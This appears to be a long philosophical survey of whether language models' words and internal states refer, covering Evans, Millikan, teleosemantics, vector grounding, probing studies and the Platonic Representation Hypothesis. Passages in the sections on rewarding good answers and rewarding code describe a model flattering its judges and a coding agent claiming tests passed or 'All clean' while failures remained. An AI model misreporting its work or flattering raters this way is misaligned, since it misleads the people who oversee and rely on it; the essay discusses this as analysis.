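Grindrod argues that even if people need intentions to establish a linguistic convention, it does not follow that everyone who later uses a word under that convention needs them too. He draws on Gareth Evans's later account of names, in which a community maintains both a practice of using a name and a body of information about its bearer. Some members, the "producers", have dealings with the bearer, can recognise it and add to the information, while "consumers" rely on what the producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", for example. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, and that their ability to answer and rephrase questions about a name's bearer shows that they have stored the information.

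Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a practice, mainly to deal with names that have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement and admits that ambiguity then needs another solution. He mentions the philosopher Eliot Michaelson's idea that what happens later in a conversation can help fix what a word referred to. Grindrod also suggests that intentions may be one of several routes to meaning.

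Grindrod's second theory is Ruth Millikan's, which requires even less in the speaker's mind. Millikan compares words to things that reproduce. People keep using a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and its meaning depends on this history, whatever the speaker is thinking. Grindrod argues that this usefulness helps explain a model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons why people used a word where they did. A program that only looks at the previous word captures very little of those reasons, and the usefulness of English does not explain the shape of an ants' trail at all. Grindrod acknowledges that the explanation works differently for models, which have analysed an enormous record of use, than for people.

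Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start with a bank that turns Lucie down for a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Examining the network's calculations would not answer her question, since different training could have turned the same program into one that predicts people's favourite films. An externalist can point to the network's training, in which the developers compared its outputs with scores that human assessors had given to millions of past cases.

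Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories include conditions that hold only for human beings, such as Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to preserve a name's reference, and that philosophers should remove these conditions before applying the theories to machines. For names, they propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. To choose between theories of this kind, they suggest preferring the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

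Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of the name "Muhammad". Millions of people have the name, so it may have no dominant source. If the source is a famous boxer, the rule implies that a model telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule based only on training. Cappelen and Dever could extend the rule to include information in the conversation, such as the customer's file, and the example would then be a much weaker objection.

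The two sides largely agree on the test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also tell readers to choose the interpretation that will teach them most, and both sides would read "bat" as the animal in the sentence about flying mammals. They disagree about whether a reader who does this has found the meaning or has only made good use of a pretence.

The remaining reply appeals to the intentions of a model's designers. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that these intentions give the model's outputs meaning and truth-value. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because its makers designed it to. Designers likewise built language models to give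 true and relevant answers. On his view, if a lightning strike assembled a perfect copy of a model, the copy's outputs would be neither true nor false, because nobody would have made it for a purpose.

Koch believes that a language model joins Kripke's chain of speakers, but Wheeler denies this. He says training uses people's posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books say. The comparison is unfair to Koch, because a trained model preserves a great deal about how people use names, while a count of "and" preserves nothing about it. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which at best repeats what its developers have published. He does agree with Koch that the model's outputs get their meaning partly from the people who wrote the training texts.

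Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions can determine what particular words in a language model's output refer to. The engineers of an older program that turns weather data into a written forecast decided which words would express which data, but no engineer decided that "those pieces" in ChatGPT's reply would refer to Guinzburg's essays. Wheeler can answer that a general intention is enough, as it is for a thermometer that displays a temperature nobody has ever thought about.

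### New names

The thermometer example comes from Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which also gives a stronger objection to relying on designers' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text had a meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald mainly ask whether a language model could be like a library, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed a view of this kind. They distinguish the basic meaning of words that an agent produces from the derivative meaning of copies. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make it.

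Unlike a photocopier, a language model also writes new sentences. To address this, Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, but if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. The second program takes that sentence and replaces the name with a different one from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is new, false and meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models preserve something similar, since models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

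Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language looks just like English but has completely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. That is true, but photocopies of the two communities' books would also be identical, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. Their example changes what the texts mean while leaving them intelligible to the people who wrote them. An externalist would treat the two models like Putnam's two Oscars, who are internally identical but mean different things by the same word.

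The library view has more trouble with names a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference, because nobody in the training data used "Marion Starlight" for him.

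Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could explain why a model's answer refers. They reject the intentions of people who rate a model's answers, because they expect that models not trained on ratings could do the task too. They also reject the user's intentions, because a program generating random prompts might produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem to refer just as well. They think readers are the most promising source, and Cappelen and Dever's test gives readers this role. But suppose a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, yet it would not be an English word. Requiring a history of human use would exclude the croak, but it would also exclude "Marion Starlight".

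The description in the example may not determine which man the name refers to, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined with Robespierre. If the model had first written "Robespierre" in its reasoning, the new name could take its reference from that one. Otherwise, the model may never have singled out either man.

Their other example avoids both problems. A model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist before, so they have no older names for the model to borrow. Coding agents do much the same when they write a new function, name it and later report on it. In that case the computer helps tie the name to the function, because calling the name runs the code, but nothing comparable ties a name to part of a picture.

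Standard theories easily explain such cases for people, because a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something. The same explanation would work for language models if they had intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which would make the premise about models false. They also express some sympathy for keeping the library view and denying that the new names refer.

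How strong this evidence is depends on what an intention is. Lederman and Mahowald appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing new, but knowing that a friend wants coffee helps us predict much of what they will do, far more easily than atomic physics would. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu teaches students and reads French. Its weights and training data explain this in principle, but the hypothesis that the model believes what it was told makes it much easier to predict. The hypothesis would fail if the model's answers about everything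 were wildly inconsistent.

According to interpretationism, having intentions requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal state. Someone who thinks it does require one of these can accept everything Lederman and Mahowald observe about the model's behaviour and still deny that it intends anything. On that view, the new names show only that attributing intentions to the model would be a convenient way to explain its behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can give this reply because they look for Sita's intention in the concepts that cause her to speak.

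In the table, "implied" marks a verdict that follows from an author's general position.

| Position | Ordinary name ("Peano") | Ambiguous word ("bat") | Newly coined name ("Marion Starlight") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Does not refer; readers pretend that it does | No fact about which sense it has | Does not refer (implied) |
| Pepp | Refers through the language in use | Has whichever sense the language and context select (implied) | Has no established use to rely on (implied) |
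| Grindrod | Refers, with the model as a consumer of the naming practice | Left open; later conversation may settle it | Does not refer while the model is only a consumer (implied) |
| Cappelen and Dever | Refers to the dominant source of the information in training | Has the sense that gives interpreters most knowledge (implied) | Can refer if interpreters gain knowledge from it (implied) |
| Wheeler | Refers because of the designers' intentions | Has the sense that makes the answer relevant (implied) | Refers if the designers' intention is general enough (implied) |
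| Lederman and Mahowald, library view | Inherits its reference from the training texts | Inherits a sense from the training texts (implied) | Has no reference to inherit |
| Lederman and Mahowald, with interpretationism | Refers, as it does for a human speaker | Has the sense that the model intends (implied) | Refers because the model intends it to |

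## What training makes an internal state about

When a coding agent reads that a test has failed, some direction in the model's vector space may become active. Theories of names and words don't help much in explaining what this state is about, because a word gets its reference largely from other people's use of it, and nobody uses a direction in a vector space to communicate. Philosophers have faced the same problem with nerve cells in animals. One influential answer is that a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about.

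### Why correlation is too weak

Informational theories of content start from cases like smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it. Under Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. If content were information in this sense, an internal state could never be mistaken, because it would be active only when the thing it was about was there.

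Lowering the required probability brings back the frog problem. The frog's state correlates better with "fly or bee" than with flies alone, and if the state means "fly or bee", it is never mistaken. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as one that any theory of representation must address. Carrying information is also not enough to give a state content, because every effect carries information about its causes and most effects are not about anything.

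The usual remedy is to add a function. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only pumping is their function. On the dominant theory, this is because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which explains why there are hearts today. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, so it is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content in the same way. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did so. They also fire when someone looks at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see a triangle's outline where none is drawn. That is an error, because the neurons' function is to detect edges and there is no edge there.

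Philosophers disagree about what determines a state's function. In his later work, Dretske appealed to learning. If an animal learns to run away when a state occurs, because that state indicates predators, the state acquires the function of indicating predators. For Ruth Millikan, a state's content is the condition that had to hold for whatever uses the state to succeed in the normal way. For Karen Neander, it is what evolution selected the sensory system to respond to. When a toad snaps at a fly, Millikan's theory suggests that the toad's state is about food, and Neander's that it is about something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea asks which states explain a system's stable success at a task, and he allows learning from feedback, as well as evolution, to supply functions. A language model's states would have no functions if only evolution could supply them.

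Leaving these differences aside, an internal state S of a system is about a condition C when:

1. S carries information about C, so that P(C | S is active) is higher than P(C).
2. The system uses S to produce its behaviour, and this works because S carries that information.
3. Evolution, learning or training kept S, or the weights that produce it, because S carried that information.

When S is active, it is correct if C holds and mistaken otherwise. For example, if S is about failed tests, a harmless log line may still activate it. That activation is mistaken because the log line doesn't change what training selected S for.

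### Five kinds of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a language model's vectors could meet conditions like these. They begin by distinguishing five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a system's internal representation of the word "dog" to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's representations of what dogs look like or how to handle them. Relational grounding connects it to the system's representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry", and epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they both mean dogs.

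They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds presuppose it. Connecting the word "dog" to a picture in the system's memory helps only if the picture is already about dogs, and the same is true of connecting it to facts in a database or to the understanding that two speakers share. Connections among words don't link any of them to the world, although they may be enough for a word like "and", whose meaning plausibly consists in the inferences it allows. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

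Coelho Mollo and Millière use this argument against Harnad's proposal to attach the name "horse" to a detector. That seems too harsh, because the detector responds to real horses and has learned to tell them from mules, so it comes close to meeting all three conditions. Their warning that a camera is not enough is more convincing. CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with their captions, connects words to images, but its training rewards only the matching. They conclude that a model needs neither images nor a robot body for referential grounding, and that having them does not guarantee it.

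They think language models easily meet the information condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. A model's training text gives it the same kind of indirect connection. The selection condition is harder to meet. Training would have to favour a state because of its relation to something outside the text, and whether it does depends on what each stage of training rewards.

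### Predicting the next token

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the training text. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in minimising this loss.

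The formula refers only to tokens, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting them is the model's immediate function. But they argue that some states may also have the function of tracking the world, because this helps the model predict tokens. For example, a thousand articles may report one football result in different words. A network could store all these wordings, or it could have a state for who won and use it to predict the words of every article. The second method needs fewer weights, and saves more as the number of wordings grows. They also point out that minimising the loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. When the text comes from a structured domain, the best compression follows that structure.

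Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. It developed internal states that track the board position, and when researchers changed those states, its predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states have the function of tracking the board because tracking it is how they helped with prediction. They admit that ordinary text has no rules as strict as Othello's, and they extend the claim only to limited domains.

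The same family of theories can also give the opposite result. Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's approach to one algorithm for producing word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a network. He argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct behaviour. Millikan's standard example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. For Mallory, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding for "water" would then be about where the word occurs, not about water. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) similarly concludes that the states of pretrained language models represent statistics about which words occur together.

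Mallory's result may not extend to every internal state. His *Formats of representation in large language models* distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of its activations. The embedding for "failed" is the same in every text, but a state that forms in a later layer as an agent reads a test log can depend on what happened in that run.

One way to decide whether a state is about the text or the world is to look at cases where the text is false. Luke's one-sentence article wrongly credited Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. A model trained on that article lowers its loss by predicting the false sentence. Othello transcripts contain no such conflicts, because every recorded move was legal, which makes the game an unusually favourable example. But training can select a state that tracks the world even when some of the text is wrong. If most articles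 get a football result right, a state that tracks who won will lower the loss overall.

A sceptic can answer that a state tracking what people write about the match would lower the loss at least as much, even when the articles are wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière's best response is that when people write that City won, it is mostly because City did win, so the result helps to explain why the state was useful. But the articles also help to explain this, and they are more closely connected to the loss. The case that pretraining alone makes states about the world is therefore suggestive at best, except where the text records its subject almost completely.

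Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue from prompts that contain examples. Given a few colour words paired with numerical coordinates, a model can supply the coordinates for "cyan", and whether its answer is right depends on the colour itself. They suggest that the model in effect optimises for this task while it processes the prompt. But its weights do not change, and no state persists because it worked, so it is doubtful that this process counts as selection.

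### Rewarding good answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on what happens after pretraining. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. States that help the model give true answers survive because they carry information about the facts. If the trained model still puts a city in the wrong country, the state behind that answer has failed to do what training selected it for. A theory of content has to allow for this kind of error.

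Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before fine-tuning, so it would be odd if this fairly marginal procedure determined whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have states with content. This is a fair answer, but fine-tuning can give a function only to states that affected the judges' choices. A model could have thousands of states left over from pretraining that no judge's choice depended on, and on this argument those states would have no content about the world.

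A more serious problem is that the algorithm has access only to the judges' choices. If judges share a false belief, training favours the answer that agrees with it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs rather than the world. Judges may also prefer answers that flatter them or sound confident. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a flattering model may be tracking what its judges approve of very accurately.

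Human ratings can still select for tracking the world if judges check the facts instead of going by tone. For example, a judge who looks up each answer in an atlas passes on information about where cities are. Reynolds makes the same point about whether ratings can correct a model. What a state is about may therefore depend on how carefully judges checked facts during training, which is a form of externalism. Someone examining the finished model usually cannot find out how careful they were.

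### Rewarding code that works

Developers can reward a model when its code passes tests, a proof checker accepts its proof or a tool returns the right result, so that the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose an agent in training sometimes stops after a failed test and sometimes revises its code. If a state that becomes active on failures leads it to revise, its code will pass more often, and training will strengthen the weights that produce the state. The state then carries information about failures, and training has kept it because the agent uses that information. This is the clearest way for training to give a state content about something other than text. Only experiments can show whether a given model has such a state.

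Tests are never complete, so training may select for a state that tracks whether code passes the tests rather than whether it is correct. If failures in training always come with the string "FAILED", a state that tracks the string will lead to as much reward as one that tracks the failures themselves. The rewards will differ only if the agent sometimes encounters failures that print something else, or sees the string when nothing has failed.

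The reward may also depend only on the final code, not on what the agent tells the user. Training could then produce a state that is about the failure and guides repairs, without selecting it for any role in accurate reporting. Such an agent could write "the tests passed" while that state correctly represented the failure.

### Content about texts

Some philosophers accept that a language model has meaningful states or outputs but think these are about language. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) argues against John Searle's claim that computers have syntax but no semantics. He argues that even a program that shuffles symbols by rule must identify each mark as a particular symbol and register its position among the others. Havlík calls these "minimal semantic contents" and denies that there is a complete gap between syntax and meaning. Reynolds reads him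 as grounding a model's meanings in its corpus rather than in the world. But Havlík's minimal contents are about symbols. An agent could identify the string "FAILED", and so have one of these contents, without having any state about the failure.

*What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant, 2025) starts from scientific models and maps. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find her way around Brussels is misusing it, because it remains a map of Lisbon whatever she intends. Ruyant concludes that what a model or map represents is determined by norms of appropriate use, which come from its makers, institutions or established practice. This view implies that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. Its makers define that class when they filter the training data, using sources such as Wikipedia as a standard of quality, and again when they fine-tune the model to be a helpful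 assistant. A chatbot's reply is then a fictional example of such a text, but it becomes an actual email or program when a person adopts it.

Ruyant denies that language models represent the world directly and gives three reasons, while admitting that these reasons are debatable. First, many tokens are only fragments of words, and such fragments cannot stand for parts of anything in the world. Second, developers train the models on text, whereas a system that represents molecules learns from data about molecules. Third, the developers call them models of language.

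The argument from tokens shows little about internal states, because attention combines a word's tokens and a later state can respond to the whole word. The argument from the name is even weaker. The argument from training data has force against a model that has only been pretrained, but Ruyant limits his conclusion to systems that do not learn from direct "worldly" inputs. That conclusion does not fully cover an agent whose reward depends on running code. His emphasis on norms may also count against his conclusion for coding agents, because developers sell them to do work and report on it, and a report that the tests passed is appropriate only if they did.

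Ruyant also asks a different question from Coelho Mollo and Millière. He asks what people can properly use a model to learn about, while they ask what its states are about regardless of how anyone uses them. A thermometer's makers decide that it is for measuring temperature, but such a decision doesn't settle what a nerve cell represents. Both views could be right if a model serves its users as a source of texts and also contains states that training selected for tracking something else.

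### The same weights by chance

If content depends on selection, then something without a history of selection has no content. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987) illustrates this. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of Davidson, which walks home and talks to his friends as he would have. Davidson denied that the replica means anything by its words or has any thoughts. Many people find this hard to believe, and Cappelen and Dever call the replica's lack of content arguably a bad result for teleosemantics.

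Coelho Mollo and Millière recast the example for language models. Developers train one model in the normal way. A second model has random weights that by chance exactly match those of the first, although it has never processed any training data. The two give the same outputs to the same prompts. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states have no content, for two reasons. The states carry no information about the world because no causal history connects them to it, and no selection has determined what would count as getting something right.

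Only the reason about selection applies to a working agent. If someone connected the accidental model to a computer and asked it to fix a program, its states would immediately correlate with failed tests, and it would find and repair the failures as reliably as the trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still have to say that none of its states is about a failure. A critic will reply that whatever explains the trained model's success also explains the accidental model's. A defender can answer that the weights explain how both models repair the program, but only the trained model has a history that makes the repair count as a success.

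In another version of the example, the second model is only pretrained, but by chance it ends up with the same weights as the first model had after fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second model's states can have the content that pretraining supplies, but not the content that comes from fine-tuning. Two models with identical weights could therefore differ in what their states are about. Ordinary copies don't differ from their originals in this way. A downloaded model has its weights because training selected them in the original, much as a heart inherits its function from earlier hearts.

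The lack of content may be temporary. *The Concept of Representation in ML* follows Shea in holding that a Swampman's states can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that even brief fine-tuning would begin to supply it. This makes the result easier to accept, but it also makes the missing content seem less important, because the first round of learning may change almost nothing in how the system works. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to accounts that derive functions from a system's causal history. An alternative of this kind could treat the two models alike, but it would need another standard for when a state is wrong.

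### Content without correction

Even if the trained model has a state about failed tests, there may be nothing that corrects the state when it is wrong. Reynolds grants that language models can have content and reference, and asks whether a system has a working way to detect and repair a new error. He calls this ability corrective control, and attributes it to what he calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with the tools, records and people that can still affect its output on a given task.

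A system with corrective control must receive information about the thing in question and be able to detect a discrepancy. The check must not repeat the original mistake, and it must show what is wrong in enough detail. Detecting the problem must also make it possible to improve the output in time. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a drift monitor that compares it with a separate standard and correctly raises an alert, which everyone ignores. The system detects its error but cannot correct it. Its readings have the same content they would have if someone acted on the alert.

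Training against tests exercises corrective control while it lasts, because the tests catch errors and the algorithm changes the weights. After training, the model keeps the effects of those corrections but not the means of making new ones. Reynolds gives the example of a model that has learned arithmetic against a checker but still cannot report whether today's figure is right. A user can correct the model for the rest of a conversation by pointing out a mistake, but unless the correction is stored, the next conversation begins with the same weights and the same mistake.

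Reynolds predicts that adding a source of information will help only with tasks that need it. For example, giving a medical model access to written guidelines should improve its answers about recommended treatments more than its answers about a particular patient's current condition, which require a measurement. He has tried the proposed analysis only on simulated data, so the prediction remains untested.

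A coding agent that can rerun its tests has most of what Reynolds requires, provided that it reads the results and acts on them. The agent that announced "All clean" had discarded the part of the code checker's output that could have activated a state about formatting errors, even if training had given it such a state.

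## When relations inside a model match relations in the world

According to theories that base content on selection, a model whose weights match a trained model's by chance has no content. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can look for content in something the two models share, such as the relations among their internal states, which are identical because the weights are. The main alternative to these historical theories holds that a state gets its content from its place in a structure of such relations.

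One version of this idea, inferential role, depends only on how the internal states relate to each other, while the other, structural correspondence, requires those relations to match relations among things in the world.

### Inferential role

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends the first version, which it calls conceptual role. Its example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of glass, make them too small to see, or sell them only online, and nobody who knows the word has considered all of these possible referents. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

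On this view, a model that assigns high probability to people attaching stamps to letters has learned part of the role that gives "stamp" its meaning. A model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it knows other parts of the role of "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell what a model means from its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Selection theories imply the opposite, that researchers should examine the training data and objective.

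Piantadosi and Hill also claim that the right relationships among concepts let a person determine what a word refers to. Putnam's two Oscars count against this as a general claim, since their word "water" had the same role but referred to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill reply that "water" already had some meaning before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role. This is reasonable, but it means that inferential role can explain what a model can do with a word without explaining what makes the model's sentences true or false.

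### A map of four cities

Structural correspondence is meant to supply the missing connection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines it as a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose that R is a relation among internal states and S a relation among things in the world. A mapping *f* from the states to the things preserves the relation if

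R(a, b) holds exactly when S(*f*(a), *f*(b)) holds.

R and S can be relations of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. The strength of these connections thus corresponds to nearness in the rat's surroundings.

A match can also be a matter of degree. The table gives the distances between four cities and invented distances between a model's vectors for their names, with ranks in brackets.

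| Pair | Distance on the map (km) | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin–Warsaw | 520 (1) | 0.3 (1) |
| Paris–Berlin | 880 (2) | 0.6 (3) |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 (3) | 0.5 (2) |
| Paris–Warsaw | 1,370 (4) | 0.8 (4) |
| Berlin–Madrid | 1,870 (5) | 1.0 (5) |
| Madrid–Warsaw | 2,290 (6) | 1.2 (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs, then

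ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94.

A value of 1 would mean that the orders are the same, and a value near 0 that they are unrelated.

The calculation assumes that we know which vector belongs to which city. Without the names, we could try all 24 ways of assigning the cities to the vectors, and the right one would give the highest correlation. But the four cities lie roughly in a row, and reversing their order, so that Madrid's vector is assigned to Warsaw and Paris's to Berlin, still gives a correlation of 0.77. With so few cities, a wrong assignment can fit quite well. This is a small example of the general objection that the same structure can fit too many different things.

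### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this kind of comparison for 18 colour terms. They took the terms' vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text, and compared them with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which distance reflects how different two colours look. A rank correlation and a linear mapping from the vectors to the colour coordinates both showed a modest but statistically significant match. However, simple counts of which words occur together also partly matched the colours, so some of the structure of colour is already present in the statistics of text.

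In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models encode where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2 and Pythia models and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, a simple function that reads a property off a model's internal states, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates.

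For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe reached an R² of 0.911 on places around the world that it had not seen in training, so it accounted for about 91% of the variation in their coordinates. R² was 0.864 for the United States but only 0.359 for New York City, where many of the places are obscure. For dates, R² was 0.835 for the deaths of historical figures, 0.885 for the release of songs, films and books, and 0.746 for news headlines. Probes generally did better on larger models, and nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, did little or no better than linear ones.

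Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could produce such results without representing space. It might have only a separate feature for each country. A probe could learn from its own training data where each country lies and then place every city at the centre of its country. It would give Warsaw and Kraków the same location, and the information about where countries lie would come from the probe rather than the model.

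To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then tested them on places in that country. Their error score for a place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position, so guessing gives 0.5. The score for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left the country out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

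Comparing distances directly, as in the four-city table, avoids this problem because it doesn't train anything on the real map. If each vector contained only an unrelated feature for the city's country, all six distances would be equal, with no order to compare. But a direct comparison can't rule out that the match comes from patterns in the text. People probably mention Berlin with Warsaw more often than with Madrid, so a model that recorded only how often cities are mentioned together could also place them roughly correctly.

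### Text and images

A model that learns only from images never encounters these habits of writing. If its vectors are related to each other in the same way as a text model's, the reason might be that both kinds of data come from the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours among the image vectors and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the text vectors. They scored the match by the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common, and better language models had higher scores.

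More recent tests suggest that the agreement is real but coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135 on the 1,024 pairs. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs instead, the score fell to 0.008. With so many candidates, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for text and images also stayed stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection, so the two models agree about broad categories.

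Koepke and colleagues also used rank correlation, the method applied above to the four cities, to compare whole tables of distances for photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Agreement between text and image models was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision models. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words, so details missing from the captions don't fully explain the gap.

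Researchers disagree about whether language models keep moving closer to vision models as they improve. In tests of 55 language models, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both groups agree that text and image models remain much further apart than models of the same kind.

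High similarity scores also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other and found that networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Since the random networks had learned nothing, their similarity must come from their shared design. This shows that a high score need not come from the world, though it doesn't explain why a text model and an image model match on particular pictures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) sets a baseline for text and images by shuffling the pairing of captions and pictures 500 times.

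Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a convergence theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which are networks that learn from pairs of related inputs. If both inputs in each pair are observations of the same scene, networks trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. A rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so the two networks' distance tables would be identical. Balestriero and LeCun also show that predicting the next token is a poor version of this training, because it pairs parts of one document instead of two observations of one scene. They argue that this is why language models align with vision only through scale.

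*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. These vectors also mostly match across language and vision models after a rotation. When the researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both pictures and text, the second model named a different object in that region. In an image classifier that had never been trained on text, the rotated vector raised the score of the matching object above almost all others. The text model's structure is therefore similar enough to the other models' structure that its vectors can influence which objects they identify in pictures. The test only concerns which object is present, so the models could still differ in the finer ways that Koepke and colleagues found.

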